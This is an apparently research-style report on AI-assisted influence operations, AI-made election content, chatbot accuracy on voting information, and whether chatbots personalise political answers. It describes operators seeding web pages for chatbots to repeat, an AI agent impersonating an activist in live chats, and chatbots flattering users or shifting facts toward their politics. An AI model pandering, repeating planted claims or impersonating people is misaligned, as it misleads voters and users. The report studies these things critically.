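The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. It thought the work looked like influence for hire but could not identify the firm or the client. According to Bot Mutiny, Darren Linvill of Clemson University told the American broadcaster NPR that AI had helped the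 operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Of these cases, this is the best example of AI helping an operation get past an editor. But some of the articles appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication.

### Where the reach came from

The operations that reached the most people generally did so through media that already had an audience.

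| Operation | Widest route to real people | Company's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign on data centres | None found beyond its own accounts | One |
| French agency's network | None found beyond its own sites and accounts | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | None found beyond its own sites and accounts | Two |
| International Burke Institute | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low Three |
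| Central African radio operation | FM radio and local news outlets | Four |
| Iranian false journalists | About a dozen online outlets | Four for articles, Two for comments |
| Russian operation in Latin America | News coverage in Latin America and Poland | Five |
| Russian state-media desks | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | None given |

(OpenAI gave the Category One rating at the end of a report that covered both the data-centre campaign and a second one about tariffs and technology. It found no meaningful spread from either.)

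The amount of text an operation produced does not predict these ratings well. The French agency published about 90 times as many articles as the Iranian operators placed, yet Anthropic found little engagement with them. The Iranian results are more informative, because the same people used the same model in two ways. Their articles appeared in outlets with substantial audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, while their batches of social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies. However, follower counts don't show how many people read the articles, and Johnson notes that the articles themselves often drew little reaction.

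OpenAI found the same pattern in the 30 covert operations it had exposed over two and a half years. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also reports that campaigns in the October case that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

Part of this pattern follows from the scale itself, because an operation enters Category Four when mainstream media carry its message, so media coverage itself leads to a high rating. A proper test would compare how many real people saw each operation's material, but the reports give only scattered figures, such as about 2,000 views for one Telegram post that matched Claude's output. The pattern is still plausible, because a radio station, unlike a new website, has listeners on its first day.

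These cases mostly support the view of Simon, Altay and Mercier that attention limits propaganda more than production does, but they are weaker evidence against the swarm argument. The Malaysian platform, which managed 1,000 accounts, was the closest to a swarm, and Anthropic found no sign that it reached real communities. But its operators were trying to inflate likes and views and evade platforms' detection. They do not seem to have spent years winning a place in such communities, the way Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to.

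The highest rating OpenAI has given an influence operation has risen over time. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the five operations in the company's May 2024 report rated above Category Two. The Russian operation of October 2026 was the first that OpenAI rated Category Five. Russian operators reached Category Six in 2016 without modern language models, and OpenAI thought the October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", so the rise should not be read as a measure of AI's growing influence. It could also mean that investigators got better at uncovering elaborate operations.

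### How far to trust the ratings

Anthropic and OpenAI rate the operations they found on their own products. They have reasons to rate an operation too high, which makes their investigators look vigilant, or too low, which makes their products look less harmful.

Some of the ratings fit Nimmo's definitions poorly. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, which was then out of power. Videos matching the stories appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Anthropic rated the operation Three, although it found no evidence that the material reached anyone beyond those channels. Under Nimmo's definition, an operation that appears on several platforms without spreading on any of them is a Two.

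Anthropic also gave an Iranian opposition network a rating of Two because it distributed its material through its own outlets, including television and shortwave radio. By that reasoning, broadcasts on Radio Lengo Songo would not count as a breakout either, since Wagner had set up the station. The Central African operation's rating of Four would then depend on the local news outlets that carried its material.

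OpenAI's Category Four rating for the Iranian articles is also debatable. Nimmo reserves that category for traditional media, which he defines as organisations whose main product is not online, such as newspapers and broadcasters. The Iranian articles appeared in small and medium-sized online outlets.

For the Russian operation in Latin America, the Polish politician's reaction seems closest to Nimmo's description of a Category Five. If schools in Lima did hold the events, an investigator could argue that this was a "concrete action" and rate the operation Category Six. The ratings reasonably separate operations that stayed within their own accounts from those that spread beyond them, but a difference of one category means little.

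OpenAI (2025) revised its assessment of an operation behind an outlet called Newstop Africa. In October 2024, the company had rated the operation Three, largely because of apparent "information partnerships". By August 2025 the outlet's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

### Small audiences that matter

The Breakout Scale can also miss operations that do not need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral. It proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations with AI, fake personas that gradually enter communities, and information held in the models. It quotes Anthropic's 2025 call for new ways to evaluate operations built on relationships.

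The operators of the Iranian opposition network had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. Impersonation like this might put someone in danger or change an activist's plans without any public post, so the network's Category Two rating is a poor measure of the harm it could do.

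In another case, Anthropic traced an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator had Claude write testimony about Sudan for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions not to mention the Emirates. The testimony was meant for diplomats, and persuading a few of them could matter more than getting a million views on X. Anthropic could not confirm whether the material reached them.

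### What the companies cannot see

Anthropic describes the cases it publishes as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Its nine operations and OpenAI's 30 therefore cannot be used to estimate how common such operations are or what the average one achieves. If a company reports twice as many next year, the increase may be due to hiring more investigators.

Early detection also makes low reach harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that it stopped the French network before it could build a real audience. But the network was already publishing in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the sites had at least two and a half months to find readers. This is some evidence that they were already failing to attract readers before Anthropic intervened, though a new website can take longer than that to find an audience.

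Each company sees only the work done on its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that operators increasingly seemed to use several models, and described a probably Russian operation that had ChatGPT write video prompts for other companies' tools. The Bangladeshi operator likewise had Claude, which could not produce images, write 1,500 image prompts. Lautman reports that investigators at All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI states that its models did not write the Burke Institute's country reports, but another company's model may have done so.

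Open-weight models leave a larger gap in the evidence, because nobody keeps a central log of their use. OpenAI reported in 2026 that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on the operators' own computers. The operators who used ChatGPT to complain about American data centres may therefore not be typical of Chinese operations. Operators who hide carefully will also appear less often in company reports than those who reveal their employer to a chatbot. The published cases could understate the skill and reach of AI-assisted operations, but nobody outside those operations can say by how much.

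The reports also don't compare each operation with how it performed before it adopted AI. Anthropic can show that Claude wrote the French agency's articles, but not how many the agency would have published with human writers or whether anyone would have read them. To measure what AI adds, researchers need to count an outlet's articles and readers before and after it began using a language model.

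## AI-made political content in circulation and in chatbot answers

Outside researchers can sometimes compare an influence operation's output before and after it adopted AI without seeing an AI company's logs. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian-linked operation. The researchers could count the site's articles in both periods, but not its readers.

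### A propaganda site before and after AI

Until September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September its wording stopped matching anything else online, though many articles still used facts, quotations and pictures from stories other outlets had published the same day. Some contained notes the operators had forgotten to delete. One note credited OpenAI's GPT-3 with generating the article, and others described the slant the operators had asked for, such as favouring Republicans.

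Wack and colleagues compared articles from before and after the switch, using 22,889 that the site posted between April and November 2023. With AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. (Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase.)

It is a little odd that AI raised output, since copying an article is at least as quick as having a model rewrite it. The operators also had AI score stories for importance, which may have helped them choose what to publish more quickly. But the operators may have changed other things at the same time, as Wack and colleagues acknowledge, and there was no similar site without AI to compare it with.

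The subjects of the articles also changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier's average score for whether an article mentioned guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. More coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel did not explain the increases. After the switch, the operators no longer needed stories that already had the slant they wanted, because they could take one from a mainstream outlet and have the model add it.

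Wack and colleagues also report that topic diversity almost doubled, but by their figures it rose about 55 per cent, from 0.29 to 0.45. The measure is a poor guide to the site's breadth because it averages the mix of topics within each article, so a site with one article on each of 28 separate topics would score zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the site broadened its coverage.

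To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawing on ten from before the switch to AI rewriting and ten from after it. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people found the site equally credible in both periods. AI rewriting therefore seems to have lowered the articles' quality little or not at all, even with a model that is now very old.

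The experiment paid people to read the articles, so it can't show whether the extra output attracted an audience to the site. The site's widest known reach came from fabricated stories about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false story that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the routine articles mostly made DC Weekly look like a real news outlet. If so, the extra articles were useful because they made a few invented stories more believable, and counting readers per article wouldn't measure that effect.

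Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that the campaign, Operation Overload, produced 587 pieces of content in eight months, most of them with AI. The researchers who counted the pieces attributed the campaign's increased output to free consumer AI tools.

### Counting fakes in elections

Early audits of election fakes found less deception than many had expected. Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and argued that people could have made similar versions of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024.

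Campaigns' open use of AI-generated ads has since grown quickly. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) gives the count for the US midterms as of early October. Franz and Ridout help run the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks campaign advertising. By mid-October the project had found more than 220 such ads, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Spending then reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That ratio implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle.

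Republican-affiliated groups made 90 per cent of the AI-made campaign ads. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI material. Most of these ads are not influence operations in the sense used here, because campaign ads normally name their sponsor. An ad can still be disinformation if it shows an opponent saying something they never said.

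Republicans then lost heavily. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) notes that James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. His win is weak evidence about the ads' effects, since nobody knows how he would have done without them, and campaigns may make more fakes of opponents who are already doing well. Small effects would still be unsurprising, because other campaign contact changed votes very little in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments.

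A focus on deepfakes may also miss much of what campaigns do with AI. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed people in Taiwan and India who make political content or counter it. They concluded that attention to deceptive deepfakes had overshadowed broader uses of AI for persuasion, and that efficiency was a main reason for using AI.

### Synthetic media in the Iran war

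Fake footage seems to have reached a much larger audience in the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) lists fakes from the first two weeks that showed missile strikes on Tel Aviv, captured American special forces and damage to a US base in Bahrain. On 1 March, as Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, an AI-generated video of the ship on fire circulated online.

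Recorded Future, a security company, also cites an analysis by another company, Cyabra, of 47 fake accounts that posted AI-generated videos of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families. The videos drew more than 40 million views, or about 850,000 per account, whereas the fake accounts in most of the AI companies' case reports attracted almost no one. Cyabra thinks that hundreds of the videos came from only two or three prompts.

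The war probably explains much of the difference. Millions of people were looking for footage of events that few could film, so operators did not have to create the demand. This fits Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that demand limits the reach of misinformation, but it also means that AI can matter a lot when demand suddenly rises and real footage is scarce. The number of views is not the number of people who watched, though, and some views may have come from other fake accounts.

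Some of the most popular material did not try to pass as real. A group called Explosive Media made videos with Lego versions of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu, and a representative said that AI let it finish a two-minute video in about a day. The group calls itself independent but told the BBC that the Iranian regime was a "customer". Since the videos were obviously not real footage, any deception was about who paid for them. Recorded Future is uncertain about the Iranian state's role in producing the most viral content.

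Iranian diplomats' accounts drew nearly a billion views in 50 days. The accounts posted many AI-generated memes, but the total includes views of all their posts.

### Why nobody knows how common AI content is

To estimate what share of political posts are AI-written, researchers usually run a detector over a large sample. If AI-written posts are rare, the estimate can be badly wrong even when the detector is accurate.

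Suppose, with invented figures, that AI wrote 10,000 of 1 million posts about an election, or 1 per cent. A detector catches 90 per cent of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human ones. It flags

10,000 × 0.9 + 990,000 × 0.02 = 9,000 + 19,800 = 28,800 posts.

Someone who took the detector's results at face value would report that AI wrote 2.9 per cent of the posts, nearly three times the true share. People wrote more than two-thirds of the flagged posts. If AI had written half of all the posts, the same detector would have flagged 46 per cent, which is close to the true share.

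Researchers can correct for this if they know the detector's error rates:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate).

Here that gives (2.88 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 1 per cent. But if they wrongly believed the false-positive rate was 1 per cent, they would get 2.1 per cent, and if they believed it was 2.9 per cent, they would conclude there was no AI content. Mistakes of this size are easy to make because a detector's error rate on short political posts may be quite different from its error rate on essays.

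*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun et al., 2024) estimates how much of the text posted on Medium, Quora and Reddit from January 2022 to October 2024 was AI-generated. The share of posts its detector attributed to AI rose from about 2 per cent to between 37 and 39 per cent on Medium and Quora, but only from 1.3 to 2.5 per cent on Reddit. The first Reddit figure predates ChatGPT, so most of it is probably false positives. Subtracting it would roughly halve the later Reddit estimate, but a similar correction would barely change the estimates for Medium and Quora. None of these figures is specific to politics.

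Counting known fakes avoids some of these errors but doesn't measure how common fakes are. The Wesleyan Media Project's count of 220 ads, for example, doesn't show how many people saw those ads or what share of all midterm ads used AI. Meta's figure is a share, but only of posts that fact-checkers chose to rate, and they may favor posts that are spreading widely or are easy to disprove. People also mistake real images for fakes. During the Iran war, some people dismissed genuine photographs of pro-government rallies as AI-generated.

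A better estimate would need a random sample of posts, weighted by how many people saw each one. Platforms hold that data and have made it harder to get. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts. Even full access to public posts would leave out private groups and conversations with chatbots.

### Planting propaganda where chatbots will find it

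Operators can plant web pages for chatbots to repeat, either through a model's training data or through the chatbot's web searches. Many researchers suspect that this is the purpose of the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. The sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages but attract few human visitors. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of 450 answers.

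Alyukov and colleagues, in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), found a much smaller problem. The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5 per cent of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8 per cent. The references mostly came in answers to narrow questions on which reliable outlets had published little, a gap researchers call a data void. On this account, the chatbots cited the Pravda network because they found little else, not because it had corrupted the models.

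The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. NewsGuard asked only about claims the network had promoted, and it wrote a third of its prompts in the style of someone trying to produce disinformation. Its result reasonably estimates how chatbots handle those claims, but not how often ordinary users encounter them. A chatbot that repeats a claim may also have got it from another source, since the network mostly republishes material from other Russian outlets.

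A larger test in June 2026 is consistent with the data-void explanation. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put 2,400 questions about American elections to six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. For practical questions, such as how to vote by mail, 60 per cent of the citations led to government sites. They saw no sign in the citations that anyone had manipulated the models' training data. Citations are weak evidence about training, though, because a model can absorb a claim without citing its source.

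They also asked questions based on a false or misleading claim, and the models refuted the claim in 91 per cent of English answers. The models did best on claims of past election fraud, which fact-checkers had covered heavily. Five of the six models failed to refute the claim in a vaguer question about people collecting other voters' ballots in North Carolina.

If data voids are the main weakness, flooding the web with old claims is a poor strategy, but a newly invented story about an obscure subject may work well. No reliable source would have contradicted the false story about Zelensky's yachts until somebody checked it. Local politics has many more such data voids. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports a Washington Post test of six chatbots on addresses in every US county. Many errors came from inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-made.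 Such pages can exist without anyone planting them on purpose, so a chatbot can spread false claims about an election without any influence operation.

The leading chatbots repeated false news claims 35 per cent of the time in NewsGuard's August 2025 tests, up from 18 per cent a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Part of the rise comes from chatbots answering more questions. By NewsGuard's count, they declined to answer 31 per cent of prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the prompts they answered, the share of responses repeating false claims rose from about 26 per cent to 35 per cent.

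### What chatbots tell voters

False information about how to vote could stop someone from voting without changing any of their opinions. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, 2026), McQue describes a test of seven chatbots that the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026).

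Error rates varied more between chatbots than between questions. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the nonprofit had done part of its testing through an API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own products. The nonprofit said Claude's answers through the API and the website were similar, but it based this on an internal comparison.

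AI companies have made the same objection before. In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported a test of leading models through their APIs. Researchers in the test judged 51 per cent of answers inaccurate, according to the broadcaster VOA. Meta called the test "meaningless" because the public would not use its model through an API. Proof News replied that voters may unknowingly use the same models through apps that other companies build on them.

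Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because a consumer chatbot can have instructions that the API version lacks. Whether the chatbot searches the web may matter most. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* describes a test of whether Claude searched the web when given more than 600 prompts about the midterms. De la Fuente and colleagues, who also used APIs for five of their six models, turned web search on. Even so, some answers cited no sources, and only a third of those were complete, compared with 63 per cent of all answers. A fair way to settle the dispute would be to ask the same questions through the API and the website on the same day and publish both sets of answers.

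Other audits found error rates from zero to more than a third. The American nonprofit States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries twice for *AI and Elections* (2026). Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by the company Forum AI.

| Audit | Date of test or report | Questions | Answers with wrong or outdated information |
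|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | Autumn 2025 | Common voter questions in six states | 8.2% for ChatGPT, 6.9% for Google |
| States United, second round | Early 2026 | Common voter questions in three states | 0% for both |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg | May 2026 | Elections, as part of a wider news test | Nearly 36% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, in English | June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states | 12% |
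| Innovating for the Public Good, in Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% |

These figures do not form a trend, because the audits used different questions, models and standards. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or past controversies, where old information is most likely to mislead. In Pennsylvania, for instance, every model wrongly said in at least one language that officials could reject a postal ballot just because the voter had left the date off the envelope. A court had ended that rule in 2025.

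Chatbot answers can contain few errors and still not be good enough to act on. In the round where States United found no errors, ChatGPT left out candidates in 89 per cent of its answers about who was running for governor, and it mentioned the state's official election site in only 39 per cent of all its answers.

De la Fuente and colleagues judged 71 per cent of chatbots' English answers accurate and complete but only 55 per cent of their Spanish ones, mostly because the Spanish answers left out necessary details.

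Chatbots may also influence whom people vote for. NPR posed as three different voters and asked five chatbots for advice on races in New York. All five declined at first. When NPR added that the voter was "in a hurry," all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative personas. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to produce this result and did not reflect ordinary use.

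Stanford APARC, a research centre on the Asia-Pacific region, describes a similar experiment that researchers ran in the last week of Japan's February 2026 election. Five models from three companies overwhelmingly directed voter profiles with left-leaning views towards the Japanese Communist Party. A lean shared by several companies' models would push many voters the same way, whereas the effects of unrelated mistakes would partly cancel out.

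## Whether AI systems divide or unify what people believe

If most chatbots lean the same way, as they did in the Japanese election experiment, and enough people consult them, people's beliefs could become more alike. Warnings about AI and shared facts more often predict the opposite, and they usually rest on an argument with four steps:

1. A chatbot writes each answer privately and adapts it to the user.
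2. People who ask about the same subject therefore receive different facts.
3. They can't see one another's answers, so they can't compare them or challenge the false ones.
4. Public debate loses its common ground, and groups end up with incompatible beliefs about the facts.

The argument starts from epistemic fragmentation in the narrow sense, where nobody knows what others have seen, and ends with the wide sense, where groups disagree about the facts. It could fail at any step. A chatbot might change its tone for each user but give everyone the same facts, or people might get different answers from their chatbots and still hear the same facts on television.

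### The original argument about advertising

Milano and colleagues made a version of this argument about online advertising in 2021. They describe four ways in which advertising can harm people. An advertisement may harm anyone who sees it, for example by making a false claim, or only the people it targets, as when a gambling company advertises to poor people. People can also lose out by not seeing a message that everyone needs, such as a health warning, or one that matters to them in particular, such as an advertisement for a job they could do.

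Bystanders used to catch many problems with advertisements because they saw the same pages as everyone else. If a carmaker shows a sexist advertisement only to people who already believe the stereotype, probably nobody who sees it will complain. When people aren't shown an advertisement at all, the problem is even harder to notice, because they don't know the advertisement exists.

Milano and colleagues argue that the two usual remedies fail. Telling people why they saw an advertisement doesn't show them what others saw. Monitoring by regulators or platforms requires detailed data on who saw what and lets the monitors decide for everyone what counts as harmful. Milano and colleagues prefer a "civic model", in which ordinary people can see part of what others see. Regulators could make targeting less precise so that some people outside the target group see each advertisement, cap the share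 of targeted advertisements, or ban targeting. Researchers could also pay a representative panel of people to share what platforms show them. The Markup, a news organisation, tried this with its Citizen Browser project, which Facebook moved to shut down on privacy grounds.

Chatbots raise the same worry about hidden differences. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) points out that someone whose question a chatbot declines to answer can't know that it answered the same question for somebody else. But anyone can question a chatbot. A teacher who can't call up an advertisement aimed at teenagers can still type a teenager's question into a chatbot and read the reply. Researchers can do this thousands of times, so chatbots are in some ways easier to audit than targeted advertisements. The teacher's check is incomplete, though, because the teacher's account lacks whatever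 the chatbot has stored about the teenager.

Some of the remedies are harder to apply to chatbots. Platforms can publish an archive of advertisements, but an archive of chatbot answers would consist of private conversations. The closest equivalent to less precise targeting might be a chatbot that ignores what it knows about a user's politics when answering factual questions. A panel of volunteers who share their conversations also seems feasible.

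### How to measure fragmentation

Researchers could test the argument with two measures. The first, the between-group gap in factual belief, is the difference between the percentage of one group that accepts a true statement and the percentage of another group that does. The second, source overlap, is the number of sources that two people both received, divided by the number that at least one of them received. It ranges from 0 (no sources in common) to 1 (identical sources).

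In a hypothetical example, violent crime fell last year, and 70 per cent of party A's voters know this but only 40 per cent of party B's do, a gap of 30 percentage points. Everybody then asks a chatbot about crime and gets an answer with five sources.

Suppose the chatbot gives everyone the national figures, and half of the people who were wrong change their minds. The share who are right rises to 85 per cent in party A and 70 per cent in party B, so the gap halves. If a typical pair of voters from opposite parties has four sources in common, their overlap is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67.

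Now suppose the chatbot guesses each user's party. It gives party A's voters the national figures, with the same effect as before, but tells party B's voters about a few cities where crime rose. A quarter of the party B voters who had previously been correct come to think that crime rose nationally. If the typical pair shares only one source, their overlap is 1 ÷ 9, or 0.11.

| | Party A, share who are right | Party B, share who are right | Gap | Source overlap |
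|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 70% | 40% | 30 points | Not applicable |
| Same answer for everyone | 85% | 70% | 15 points | 0.67 |
| Answer depends on party | 85% | 30% | 55 points | 0.11 |

The gap widens even if every statement about the cities is true, because party B's voters draw a false conclusion from an unrepresentative selection of facts.

The gap would also shrink if party A's voters came to believe, wrongly, that crime had risen. Researchers therefore need to report how many people are right as well as how far apart the groups are. Low overlap can be harmless if two people read different newspapers that print the same figures. Chatbots vary their answers even for identical users, so researchers should compare the overlap between voters of opposite parties with the overlap between two identical users.

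### Whether answers depend on the user's politics

Timoneda tested six AI systems in 7,500 conversations. In most of them, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned view over several messages, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI models scored the replies from 0 to 10. A reply scored 10 on abortion if it said abortion should be legal in all cases, and 10 on climate change if it fully agreed with the scientific consensus.

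| System | Share of abortion replies that took a position | Average abortion score, lowest and highest user group | Average climate score, strong sceptics and strong believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 4.8 to 8.4 | 9.98 and 10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 0.1 to 8.2 | 9.97 and 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 6.7 to 8.4 | 9.97 and 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.1 to 4.1 | 6.78 and 8.35 |
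| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Near the middle | 9.82 and 9.94 |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | No positions taken | 9.47 and 10.00 |

The answers users got about abortion depended heavily on who they were and which system they used. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its replies to strongly conservative users, but in only about 3 per cent of its replies to everyone else. An audit of average positions alone would miss this, because a system that refuses everyone and a system that agrees with everyone can both average near the middle.

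The climate results matter more for fragmentation, because people can disagree about abortion law while accepting the same facts. Four of the systems gave sceptics and believers almost exactly the same account. Gemma also stated the consensus when it took a position, but it avoided taking one in almost half of its replies to sceptics. Grok was the clear exception, taking the sceptics' side outright in about a quarter of its replies to them and calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. It scored 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves, higher than with strong believers, so agreeing with the user can't fully explain its answers.

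All six systems followed the user's taste about pineapple on pizza. They can evidently adapt, so their firmness on climate change probably reflects how developers trained or instructed them, and a later version could behave differently. Timoneda found that when Grok 3 took a position on abortion, it gave liberal and conservative users opposite answers, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

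*AI Pandering* (2026) found more adaptation on factual subjects. In its audit of ChatGPT and Grok, AI-driven personas discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. Timoneda, by contrast, found that answers on vaccine safety were about as stable as those on climate change.

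The two studies may be measuring different things. A chatbot can tell two people that vaccines are safe while sounding less sure to one of them, and a score based on its position could miss that difference. *AI Pandering* also appeared before the release of the GPT model that Timoneda tested, and its personas held open conversations instead of following a fixed script.

Chatbots can pick up a user's politics from the question alone. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models matched questions that differed only in politically loaded words, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change of wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for closed ones. Turning off a chatbot's memory would therefore not make its answers the same for everyone. (The questions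 were about contested policies, so this is again stronger evidence about opinions than about facts.)

### What chatbots learn in ordinary use

Scripted users state their views more clearly than many real people do. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then generated political explanations with and without each student's chat history, and asked the students how well the explanations reflected their views.

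The history changed the explanations only when the model could infer the student's politics. According to the students, GPT-4.1 Mini did so at least somewhat accurately for 71 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 per cent. In those cases, the explanations moved towards the student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This change is modest, and the evidence comes from real conversations but from a small sample and models that are now old.

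Memory features can also be erratic. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to give ChatGPT political memories by talking to it. It saved one persona's view on abortion after eight messages, but failed to save another persona's support for gun rights after eleven. Once it had stored several views, its answers to other questions changed. It mentioned the economy and local matters more often to the Republican-leaning persona, and democracy and global matters more often to the Democratic-leaning one. The study used only eight questions and a few personas, so it can show that this happens in a commercial product but not how often.

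### Whether users receive different sources

AI systems may cite different articles to two people even when they give them the same answer. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same ten search results for each of five questions about the US midterms. The models received either no information about the user or a one-sentence memory, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Hagar recorded which articles the models cited across 3,000 trials.

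A memory that the user liked a particular publisher raised the chance that one of the first three citations came from that publisher by 33 to 39 percentage points. Political identity had a much smaller effect. A memory that the user was a Republican moved the first three citations to the right by about as much as swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user was a Democrat had no clear effect, perhaps because the citations already leaned left. Memories about the user's job also had no clear effect.

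One memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It raised the share of answers citing an article with a false or conspiratorial claim by 6.3 percentage points on average. The increase came mainly from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited such articles in 54 per cent of answers with this memory and 24 per cent without it. The OpenAI models never cited such articles. A chatbot may cite an article to dispute it rather than endorse it, but the link still directs the user to the article.

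The number of citations also affects overlap. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles, and any two selections of seven from ten share at least four. The OpenAI models cited about three. If they had picked at random, two users would have had only about one article in common, even without personalisation. Overlap could be lower in real use, because Hagar fixed the search results, while a commercial chatbot might search for different things for different users.

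### One-sided questions and flattering answers

Users can also bring one-sided information on themselves. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), an early experiment cited by Jain and colleagues, found that people searched more selectively with a conversational AI system than with ordinary web search. The bias grew when the system expressed an opinion that matched theirs. The models of that period were much weaker, but the explanation doesn't depend on their quality, because someone who types "why is nuclear power dangerous" is asking for only one side of the evidence.

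Chatbots can make this worse through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The study concerned personal conduct, not politics.

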